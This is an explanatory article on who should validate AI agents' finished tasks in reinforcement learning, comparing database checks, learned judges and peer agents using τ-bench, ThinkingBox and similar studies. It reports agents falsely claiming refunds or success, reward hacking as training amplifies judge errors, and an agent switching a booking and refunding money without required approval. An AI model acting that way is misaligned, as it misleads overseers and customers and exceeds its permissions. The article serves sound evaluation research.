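# Who should validate an AI agent's finished task: a peer agent, a learned reward model or external labelled data

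## What it means to validate an agent's task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Companies use agents to fix software, book travel and handle customers' complaints. Developers improve agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. A validator decides which attempts earned the reward. It may be a person, a program or another model.

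Three kinds of validator can check an agent's finished task. An external check bases its verdict on facts fixed outside the system, such as human labels, reference answers, software tests or the required final state of a database. A learned judge is a model that reads the attempt and returns a score. A peer agent is another acting agent of a similar kind that inspects, scores or votes on the work, or does the same task itself.

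Developers cannot rely on an agent's own report that it completed a task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims in coding agents' reports overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding, but the search page still requested 100 at a time.

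### From verdict to reward

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. It consists of the agent's messages, its tool calls, the results of those calls and the final state of whatever it was working on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the final state deserves separate attention. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

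In training, the agent produces a trajectory and the validator gives it a numerical score, often just 1 or 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring trajectories more likely, and the adjusted model makes the next batch of attempts. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing actions.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and *SLEA-RL* (2026) applies to agents' multi-step trajectories. It compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and the validator accepts three. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each accepted attempt gets about +1.3 and each rejected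 one about −0.8. Training then makes the steps of accepted attempts more likely and those of rejected attempts less likely, while limiting the size of each update. In the simplest version, every step of an attempt gets the same number, so a mistake in an accepted attempt is reinforced too.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reports groups of 8 to 64 attempts for agents that navigate websites and apps, where each attempt is slow. Verdicts that are rare within a group have the largest effect on training. If all eight attempts fail but the validator wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets about +2.6, twice what a genuine success received in the example above.

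### Telling the validators apart

The validators differ in what evidence is available to them, where their standard for a right answer comes from, and whether training changes them along with the agent.

| Validator | Evidence | Knowledge of the right answer | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External check | Final state, answer or test results | People or programs that settled it in advance | No |
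| Learned judge | The trajectory or answer it receives | Its own training, its instructions and sometimes a reference | Sometimes, if developers retrain it |
| Peer agent | What it finds with its own tools, or its own attempt | Its own ability, often close to the agent's | Sometimes, alongside the agent |

Jiang poses a stricter version of the last question, in which a validator is independent of the agent only if its ranking of attempts depends solely on those attempts and on material fixed before training. Copies of the agent's own model do not count as such material, so a peer that began as a copy is not independent even if its weights never change, because it may have inherited the agent's biases.

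Real systems mix the categories. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model, a network that outputs a score, on verdicts from a rule that checked answers for correctness, so the model learned from an external check. *OpenReward* (2025) uses automatically verifiable rewards to train a reward model that uses tools. A judge may also compare the work with a reference, meaning a correct answer, expert rubric or required end state. *CompassVerifier* (2025) calls this objective judgment, as opposed to subjective judgment of qualities such as usefulness or creativity. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests the same judges with and without the correct answer and compares both sets of verdicts with a program's.

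Judges and peers are just as hard to tell apart. A model that receives a transcript and a scoring prompt is a judge, but the same model can act as a peer if it can log in to the system where the agent worked. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, contrasts a passive judge, which scores only a fixed set of material, with an active one, which gathers missing evidence before scoring.

Published surveys classify feedback for agents differently. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into internal, external, multi-agent and human feedback. It discusses model judges under human feedback, as a way to reduce the need for people. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists textual feedback, internal rewards such as the model's own confidence, external rewards and implicit rewards. Jiang classifies feedback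 by its source: humans during training, material fixed beforehand, the environment or the agent itself.

The schemes differ on majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Gao and colleagues class the vote as external, while Jiang classes it as coming from the agent. Jiang's classification is more useful for training, because the vote changes whenever the policy does.

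### A refund, checked three ways

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for one $40 order, and its agent has instructions to refund the duplicate. The agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

An external check queries the payments database and compares it with the required end state, which is one refund of $40 against the second charge and no other changes. An agent that claims to have issued the refund but hasn't will fail. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to simulated customer service. An attempt earns its reward only if the final database is identical to the annotated one and the agent's messages contain the required information. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a similar test in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where an order's status might have to read "refunded".

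The check can still accept bad work. If the agent broke the shop's policy by issuing the refund without the customer's confirmation, the database looks the same as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues concede that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined the successes τ-bench credited to three models and found that 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and setting, hid a violation, such as a breach of policy or an invented detail. A GPT-5 judge did the scoring and the researchers analysed 131 cases by hand, so the range includes some of the judge's own errors.

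Validation can reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer. The same model's score on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the tasks and grading and ran the model with less restrictive software. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991….

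The timing of a check can also make it wrong. In a customer-service task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the first refund returns only "processing", and a later lookup shows whether it completed or failed. A check that runs too early may reject a refund that goes through an hour later, or accept one that never goes through if it treats "processing" as good enough.

A learned judge is given the transcript, including the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the agent's last message, but it cannot check the account itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how much this matters, using 9,876 τ²-bench attempts. Of the 1,730 attempts that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming success. In one of these, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. Advani then tested how well five judge models could tell such false successes from real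 ones. The best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

The agents' wording explains much of the judges' failure. Three of the judges rated attempts as markedly more complete when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted failure, whatever had happened in the database. A judge might likewise reject a correct refund because the agent ended with hesitant wording. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

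The transcripts did contain usable signs of failure, though. Advani trained a simple text classifier on labels derived largely from the database verdicts, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Its score fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline cases and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so the patterns it had learned were largely specific to one kind of business.

The peer opens the account to check the refund. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a similar system called ProRe, which breaks the evaluation into small probes of the live environment. This improved the precision of the reward and the success of the agents trained on it. With the right access, a peer can inspect the same account data that the external check uses. But it lacks the annotated end state, so it must work out for itself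 which charge was the duplicate and what the policy allows. It will approve a wrong refund if it misreads the policy in the same way as the agent, and reject a correct one if it opens the wrong order or looks before the refund has posted. A peer with permission to change the account could also try to correct the apparent problem and leave the customer with $40 too much.

Advani's data offer weak evidence for independent inspection. False claims of success made up only 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. The evidence comes from one domain with 15 such cases, and Advani treats the link as a hypothesis.

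### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a failed attempt that the validator accepts, such as one where the agent's closing message reports a refund that was never issued. A false negative is a successful attempt that the validator rejects. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts it rejects.

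The harm done by a validator's errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, it accepts 45 good attempts and 5 bad ones. If only 10 succeed, it accepts 9 good attempts and 9 bad ones, so half of all rewards go to failures. The validator is therefore much less trustworthy on hard tasks, where the agent has most to learn.

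### Why training is harder on a validator than testing

Developers also use validators only to measure a finished agent, in which case the verdicts do not affect its attempts. The validator misjudges some attempts, so the score is somewhat off, and people can estimate the error by checking a sample by hand.

Training can also tolerate a good deal of random error. Jiang calculates that a validator with accuracy *a* ranks a successful attempt above a failed one in a fraction *a*²/(*a*² + (1 − *a*)²) of the pairs it does not score as ties. At 80% accuracy, this is 94%. The formula assumes that errors are independent across attempts and equally likely for successes and failures.

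Errors with a pattern are different because training can amplify them. Suppose one attempt in a hundred ends with the agent claiming a refund it never issued, and the judge accepts nine in ten such claims, while ordinary attempts pass half the time. In a one-off evaluation, this inflates the success rate by 0.9 percentage points. In training, the false claims score above the group's average, so GRPO makes them more likely and each new batch tends to contain more of them. Repeated sampling and reinforcement in effect search for the validator's mistakes, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. The result is reward hacking, in which the agent earns the validator's approval without doing the intended task.

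*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked the effect with two judges, one that supplied the reward and a more capable one that served as the gold standard. As policies trained with conventional judges, their rewards kept rising while their scores from the gold-standard judge began to fall. A judge's accuracy at the start of training therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy at the end.

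Some developers respond by updating the validator during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, with 10% older data mixed in. WebRL, a training method for web agents, also fits its reward model to the current policy's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* still lists the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open challenge.

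## The case for external labelled data and checks

An agent can sway a learned judge through the wording of its last message, as Advani found with false claims of success. That wording can't affect a check that looks only at the payments database, because the task's authors set the correct outcome before the agent started. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, says the principle behind ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for running and grading business agents, is to grade "the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate".

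A fixed rule also gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same record. Flynt (2026), whose *GroundEval* framework scores agents without a model judge, argues that a change in score between two versions of an agent must then come from the agent and not from the grader. Developers can also inspect the verdict. When an attempt fails in ThinkingBox, they can see which field of which record had the wrong value. A model judge's explanation of its score is itself model-generated text and may not reflect how the judge reached that score.

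### Labels, answers, tests and end states

External checks take four forms, which differ in what people prepare and in how far that preparation stretches.

| Form | What people prepare | Scores new attempts without a person? | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled trajectory | A verdict on one recorded attempt | No | Reviewers disagree or overlook a step |
| Reference answer | The correct answer | Yes | A lucky guess also matches |
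| Executable test | A program that runs against the finished work | Yes | The tests omit a requirement |
| Final-state check | The records that should exist at the end | Yes | Some violations leave no record |

Human labels catch the widest range of failures, because a person reading a trajectory can notice a rude reply or a breach of policy that no database field records. But each label applies to only one attempt, and training produces thousands of new attempts. Developers who want to reuse old labels on those attempts must use them to train a learned judge.

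A reference answer can be used to score any number of attempts. In text-to-SQL tasks, for example, an agent turns a question into a database query, and the check runs the query and compares the result with the reference answer. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* reports that an agent trained on this feedback got 46.9% of queries right, compared with 21.9% for the best model without such training. The paper comes from Scale AI, which sells labelled data and so has an interest in the result.

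Executable tests suit work that a computer can run, such as software. The data company AfterQuery describes training an agent in a container, an isolated computing environment, where the agent types commands for up to 20 turns. A test script then runs in the same container. The share of tests passed makes up 80% of the reward and efficiency the other 20%, so an attempt that passes eight of ten tests earns 0.64 from the tests. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from differences between attempts even if none in the group fully succeeds, though it also rewards unfinished work.

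Final-state checks, such as the refund check described earlier, suit agents that change records. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies such checks to 224 tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar, comparing the changes an agent made with the changes the task required.

### How ThinkingBox turns a database into a reward

ThinkingBox's benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains how the system grades one of these tasks, in which a traveller wants a quiet room.

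Before the attempt, the system loads a fresh set of records in which the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. The task designers have already specified the required outcome, which the agent cannot see: the booking lists a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines, and the ticket is solved with the correct resolution. The agent talks to a simulated user, a language model that gives the booking reference and room preference only when asked, and can change records only through the task's tools.

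When the conversation ends, the system computes a hash of the database, a short string that changes if any value in the database changes. It compares this with the hash of the required database. If the agent forgot the request, left the ticket open or altered someone else's booking, the hashes differ and the attempt fails. The agent must also tell the traveller that the room is subject to availability. The database doesn't record this, so a judge model decides, yes or no, whether the agent said it.

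Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the verdict as a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if the attempt passes that check and 0 if it fails, so one failed check makes the verdict V equal 0. In training, V is the reward, so the agent gets nothing for intermediate steps, and any route to the required state earns 1.

Li and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, using GRPO. They first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 tasks with an estimated success rate between 8% and 90%. None of the 187 is in the benchmark. Each training step scheduled 18 groups of eight attempts, and the system replaced any group with identical verdicts because it gave GRPO no training signal. Over 50 steps, checking attempts against the 187 prepared outcomes produced at least 7,200 verdicts without anyone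 reading a transcript.

The researchers then ran the model 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks, or 10,140 attempts in all.

| Result for Qwen3.8-27B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 | 453 | 446 |

Li and colleagues report the average success rates. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports the rise from 38 to 107, and *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary by the Korean developer community PyTorchKR, reports the slight fall from 453 to 446. The model mostly became more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, but it still fell well short of Claude Opus 5, which passed 241 tasks on every attempt.

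In one benchmark task, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, in 15 of 20 attempts, the model made the switch without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20. A judge that scored helpfulness might have rated the earlier behaviour higher.

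Li and colleagues trained two other Qwen models with a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Qwen3.6-27B rose from 32.94% to 53.17%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 5.65% to 13.33%, and most of its gain came from retail, where it succeeded in a fifth of its attempts before training. In the online bank's IT tasks, it rose only from 1.15% to 2.36%. An exact check does little for a model that almost never succeeds, because there are few successes to reward.

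The experiment shows that a final-state check can train an agent, but not that it trains one better than a judge would, because all three training runs used the same kind of reward. The benchmark also uses the same grading rule as the training, so part of the gain could come from learning what ThinkingBox's checks require rather than from better service in general. PyTorchKR found conflicting descriptions of how far the result generalises. Microsoft's blog post described the benchmark as outside the training distribution, while the notes accompanying the code described it as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow and disclaimed the stronger description. Microsoft has not released the 187 training tasks, which would help settle this.

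Li and colleagues also examined which failures simpler signals would have missed. Of the 79,853 failed attempts they collected from 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent used a tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. The database comparison found a mismatch in 99% of all the failures. The simpler signals are crude, though, and a learned judge that read the whole transcript would presumably catch some of the failures they miss.

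### Right answer, wrong evidence

An agent can reach a correct result using evidence it had no right to use, or no evidence at all. Flynt calls such a result "state-invalid correct". Suppose a manager asks whether Morgan, an employee, could have known by 5 March that a customer, Acme, was likely to leave. A report dated 12 March lists Acme as a risk. An agent that answers yes based on the report may be right about Acme, but Morgan could not have read the report in time. The same problem arises if an agent answers an engineer's question from sales records that engineers may not see, or reports that a document doesn't exist after searching in only one place.

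GroundEval therefore scores the agent's path as well as its answer. The software monitors an agent's run and drafts a contract listing the places an agent must search, the records it may open and the dates that apply. A person corrects the draft. The software then compares each new run's tool calls with the contract and produces an answer score and a trajectory score. On questions about whether something is absent, the answer counts for 30% and the trajectory for 70%. The software multiplies the total by (1 − *v*)², where *v* is the share of the agent's tool calls that broke access or date rules. If half the calls broke those rules, the agent keeps a quarter of its score.

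In Flynt's main example, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a certain page on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page. Its response scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, giving 0.191 overall. The judge models Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored the same response at 0.90 and 0.85.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Flynt gave the judges the question and the agent's prose, but not the record of its searches or the correct answer. The agent's answer was also wrong in all three of Flynt's worked examples, including this one, so checking against a reference answer would have caught every error. None of the examples shows a correct answer based on bad evidence.

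Flynt's totals are better evidence for the argument. Of the test's 96 questions about a simulated company, 39 were about whether something was absent. On those 39, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers averaged 0.359 when it could search the company's records and 0.487 when it had no access to them. A reward based only on the final answer would have favoured guessing over searching on these questions.

Scoring the path carries its own risk, as Microsoft's engineers warn. A test that requires tool calls in a set order will fail an agent that sensibly opens the support ticket first or repeats a lookup after a temporary error. Flynt's contracts avoid this by setting boundaries without prescribing a sequence. A developer can therefore accept any route to the right end state and still penalise an agent for opening forbidden records. But someone has to write the boundaries, and a contract drafted from one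 run will omit any system the agent didn't touch in that run, unless the reviewer notices the gap.

### When the check itself is wrong

When people make mistakes in writing external checks, those mistakes become part of the standard. Liu (2026) measured this effect in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* by regrading old trajectories. Liu ran no agents, so every change in score came from the grading.

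A new release of τ²-bench substantively changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, while the airline's database and policy stayed the same. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored attempts, 77 verdicts flipped, some to pass and others to fail. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. If the new criteria are right, nearly one in ten verdicts under the old ones were wrong, and an agent training on the old criteria would have received those wrong verdicts as rewards.

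The benchmark's banking tasks went through a similar correction, which the maintainers announced in advance. It reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu accepts that none of the errors in the study changes which generation of models is stronger, but small differences between closely ranked models are much less reliable.

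Software faults distorted scores more than disputed criteria did. For four files of telecom attempts, the re-grading program misidentified the agent's mode and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the agent had used, which lowered scores by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings about individual tool calls but no error, and it still printed the new scores.

A check can also fail to run. The original τ-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Princeton researchers, a general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending the conversation. Only 51% of its attempts reached the grader, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. After Liu graded those ungraded attempts, the agent's success rate on the 41 affected tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed its 13-point gap with an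 agent built for the benchmark.

The correction should be interpreted with care, because most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the success rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The 23 attempts that now passed were real successes, though, because the agent had made the required change in each one.

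In training, a fault like this would teach the agent to end conversations the way the grader requires, however good or bad its work is. Developers can limit the harm by separating failed attempts from ungraded ones. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox that reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them against the agent. In Li and colleagues' published scores, however, system errors count as failed attempts.

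Executable tests also have gaps. Liu cites an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where incorrect repairs passed because there were too few test cases. The rankings changed once researchers added more tests. An agent in training may learn to exploit such gaps.

Human labels can also be wrong, but one small comparison in Li and colleagues' paper favours people over models. The researchers checked whether ThinkingBox's simulated user invented facts, since an invented booking reference could make a competent agent fail. Two people labelled 120 of the simulated user's messages using written rules, after practising on 40 others. They agreed on 114, and both changed some of their labels after discussing the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had already labelled the same messages, debating any they disagreed on, and had flagged 60 as containing unsupported claims. One person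 confirmed only 32 of those flags and the other only 30. A single message is much easier to label than a trajectory with dozens of tool calls, so people could well disagree more over whole attempts.

Defenders of external checks can fairly reply that Liu found these errors because the checks were open to inspection. The rules, code and trajectories were public, and the audit took a few days and required no new model runs. Maintainers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reproduced the three errors that involved their leaderboard and posted notices within five weeks. A developer can correct a faulty criterion once and re-grade every stored attempt, whereas a judge model's errors are spread across its weights and may recur in another form.

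But repeatability did not reveal the errors, because a faulty check gives the same wrong verdict every time. Each wrong score in Liu's study also looked plausible. The leaderboard's maintainers left the stored scores unchanged and added notes beside them. Liu recommends that maintainers report every score with the share of attempts that reached the grader and the version of the grading code, and publish a list of changed verdicts whenever they re-grade. Developers could do the same for rewards, so that if they corrected a criterion during training, they would know which earlier updates had relied on the old one.

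### Valid work that the check rejects

Each ThinkingBox task has exactly one correct end state. This makes grading simple, but many business problems have several reasonable solutions. A hotel might compensate a guest with a refund or a free night, and a check written for the refund would fail an agent that offered the free night.

Li and colleagues had reviewers examine each task individually, read full transcripts for signs of a brittle check, and revise or remove any task for which the policy supported conflicting outcomes. This protects the accuracy of the verdicts but reduces coverage. An agent trained only on the remaining tasks gets no practice at choosing between defensible options, and its benchmark score doesn't measure how it would choose.

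Developers could instead compare only the fields that matter. Microsoft's engineers show a version of the quiet-room test that checks only the booking's special requests and the ticket's status and resolution. This would accept more valid solutions but miss side effects. In Li and colleagues' analysis, 43% of failed attempts left some extra, unintended change in the records. Comparing the whole database detects such changes, but checking three fields might not.

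All-or-nothing grading can also hide how close an attempt came to succeeding. After training, Qwen3.8-27B left the hotel booking untouched in all 20 attempts, but PyTorchKR notes that only 19 matched every expected record. The other attempt avoided the costly mistake but still scored 0, the same as an attempt that refunded the traveller without approval. Partial credit would distinguish these attempts, if the task's designers could agree on how much each record is worth.

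### Tasks with no end state to check

Some requirements can't be checked in a database, such as the warning about availability in the quiet-room task. For these, Microsoft's engineers limit the judge to one narrow question and check everything else with fixed rules. Thirty of the 507 tasks include such a question.

For the other 477, the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent tells the customer. An agent could make the correct refund, tell the customer it had refused one and still earn full reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but accept it to keep the verdict repeatable, since adding a judge to every task would bring back the inconsistency they wanted to avoid. That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures whether work gets done. Using the verdict as a training signal is riskier, because it gives the agent no incentive to report its work accurately, and customers depend on that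 report.

Another option is to redesign the task so that its result can be checked. GroundEval requires agents to submit their conclusions in set fields, such as whether a document exists or which event caused another, and then scores the fields by rule. This works for questions with a definite answer. Flynt excludes style, persuasion and other subjective qualities from the framework. A developer training an agent to write market reports could check that every cited document exists and every figure matches its source, but a report can pass both checks and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

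## The case for a learned reward model or judge

The strongest argument for a learned judge is that it can score work that a fixed rule can't fully check. For example, a rule can confirm that a market report cites real documents, but not that it answers the question. A learned judge can also score thousands of attempts cheaply and give partial credit to unfinished ones.

Much of the work companies want from agents cannot be checked exactly. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025), who train agents at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, report that data with checkable answers are scarce and need costly annotation. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate ordinary phone apps such as Amazon and Booking.com from screenshots, without access to the apps' internal records. They argue that verifying such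 a task takes reasoning roughly as complex as doing it. This favours a capable model over a fixed rule, but it also means that some tasks will be hard for the model to judge.

Exact checks, where they are possible, can take months to build. The developers of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, wrote about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 tests over 14 months, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Fixed rules also miss valid solutions. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 attempts by web agents and found that the rules in common benchmarks tend to understate how often agents succeed. A judge, by contrast, costs a few cents per transcript, according to *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study of how companies choose between customer-service agents.

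### Learning scores from preferred pairs

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons because people usually compare two attempts more consistently than they score each one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) collects such comparisons for agents. Each example contains the available tools, the user's request and two full trajectories, with a label for the better one. The criteria include planning, use of the tools' results and recovery from errors.

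The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians, turns the comparisons into scores. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two attempts, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an attempt in which the agent confirmed a refund with the customer before issuing it, and 0.5 to one in which the agent didn't ask. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer the first attempt. If the person does, training pushes the two scores slightly further apart, in proportion to the remaining 18%. If the person prefers the second, training pushes the scores towards each other more than four times as hard. After training on many comparisons, the model can score attempts that nobody has compared.

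The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 82%, so the scores rank attempts without showing whether either one completed the task. In GRPO, a reward model can therefore give a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, because training reinforces the ones it ranks highest. This helps if those attempts came closest to succeeding, but does harm if they were merely well worded. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a group split between 0.50 and 0.51 produces updates as large as one split between 0 and 1.

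### Giving a model written criteria

A prompted judge needs no training of its own. The developer gives an existing language model the task, the trajectory and a set of criteria, and the model returns a verdict. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, publish their whole prompt, which asks for three separate verdicts:

- Quality: whether the agent completed everything the user requested.
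- Faithfulness: whether the tool results support what the agent reports from them.
- Utility: whether the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, whatever the agent then wrote.

The prompt tells the judge to ignore any instructions inside the agent's text and not to count an honest report of failure as completed work. The judge answers yes, partial or no to each question, and only a yes counts as a pass. A fixed table then converts the three verdicts into a reward.

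| Verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes all three | 1.5 |
| Faithful, but either incomplete or short of evidence | 0.5 |
| Enough evidence, but an unfaithful answer | 0 |
| Too little evidence, and an incomplete or unfaithful answer | −0.5 |

Suppose a user asks three questions and the agent finds the evidence for all of them. It scores 0.5 if it answers two accurately and leaves out the third, but 0 if it answers all three and invents a figure. A check of the final answer alone would probably fail both responses.

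A judge can produce finer grades in other ways. Li, Hu and Wang ask their judge the same yes-or-no question several times and average the answers. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a judge that compares every pair of attempts in a group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts. An attempt's reward is 1 point for each win plus 0.5 for each tie. This can separate two acceptable attempts when only one bases its answer on the tool results, whereas a pass/fail judge would give both the same score.

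### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same attempts. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests both a judge and a hand-coded checker on the same 120 tasks.

| Study | Attempts | What the judge assessed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beechey and colleagues, English | 147 | Success of phone tasks | 90% | 0.91 |
| Beechey and colleagues, Chinese | 149 | Success of phone tasks | 89% | 0.85 |
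| Yue and colleagues | 100 | Quality | 89% | – |
| | | Faithfulness | 83% | – |
| | | Utility | 81% | – |
| Li, Hu and Wang | 925 | Final answer | 65.30% | 0.76 |
| | | Tool use | 74.59% | 0.85 |
| *OpenComputer* | 120 | Success of computer tasks | 79% | – |

Most of these results make a judge look usable, though the details weaken them somewhat. Beechey and colleagues tried nine versions of their judge and report the best one for each language, using the same attempts to choose it and to measure it. The scores would probably be slightly lower on a fresh sample.

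Yue and colleagues' reward depends on the combination of the judge's three verdicts, but they report accuracy only for each verdict separately. Based on those accuracies, the judge got all three right on somewhere between 53 and 81 of the 100 trajectories.

Errors also accumulate when a task has several requirements. The judge in *OpenComputer* agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of the 120 tasks, since one wrong item can reverse the verdict. The coded checker agreed with people on 113 tasks. It could read the state of each application directly, while the judge received only part of the terminal's output and had to infer the rest.

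Li, Hu and Wang test a way to make judging easier. Their judge decides whether the agent made all the tool calls needed to answer the question, rather than whether the final answer is right. They reason that it is easier to see whether an agent gathered enough information than whether it used the information correctly, and the higher accuracy in their comparison appears to support this.

Human labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 attempts that Lù and Kazemnejad's reviewers had marked as successful and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. This is one expert's opinion of a small sample, but it suggests that some apparent errors by judges are mistakes in the human labels.

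### What F1 and accuracy hide

F1 combines two questions: how many of the attempts that the judge accepted were successes, and how many of the successes it accepted. In terms of counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × accepted successes / (2 × accepted successes + accepted failures + rejected successes)

The F1 formula does not count correctly rejected failures. If 80 of 100 attempts succeed and a judge accepts all 100, its F1 is 0.89 even though its false positive rate is 100%. In training, that judge would give every attempt the same reward.

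Beechey and colleagues' results show that a higher F1 can accompany a higher false positive rate. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the judge accepted about 6 of 59 failed attempts in English (10%) and about 6 of 95 in Chinese (6%). Its F1 was higher in English mainly because more attempts succeeded and it recognised a larger share of the successes. The counts are too small to show that the judge is stricter in Chinese.

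The same arithmetic changes the meaning of Li, Hu and Wang's comparison. If F1 refers to successful attempts, as it usually does, the final-answer judge correctly rejected about 91 failures and the tool-use judge only about 43. The tool-use judge was more accurate because it accepted about 134 more successes. If both judges were also scored against the same human labels, the tool-use judge accepted more than half of all failed attempts, and a judge that accepted everything would have been at least 70% accurate. The tool-use judge's 74.59% accuracy would then be at best a small improvement over accepting everything, and possibly none, while the final-answer judge's 65.30% would be worse.

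A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can mislead in the same way. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses one judge to assess agents and another to assess the simulated users they talk to. The user judge agreed with human labels 77% of the time, but 90 of the 100 users had passed, so approving every user would have scored 90%. The agent judge did much better at rejecting failed work, which matters for rewards. Human labellers marked 56 of 100 agent attempts as failures, and the judge accepted only 2 of those. The researchers chose it partly for this strictness, accepting that it would reject some good work.

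A judge can be too strict. *PROBE* (2026) tests a judge that looks for breaches of policy by agents. Human annotators agreed on 207 of 208 cases and found breaches in 20% of those 207. The judge reported breaches in 77%, including 121 of the 165 cases where people found none. An agent trained on those verdicts would lose reward for most of its acceptable behaviour. Researchers can partly correct for such errors once they have measured the error rates, but measuring them requires human labels.

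### Do agents improve when a judge supplies the reward?

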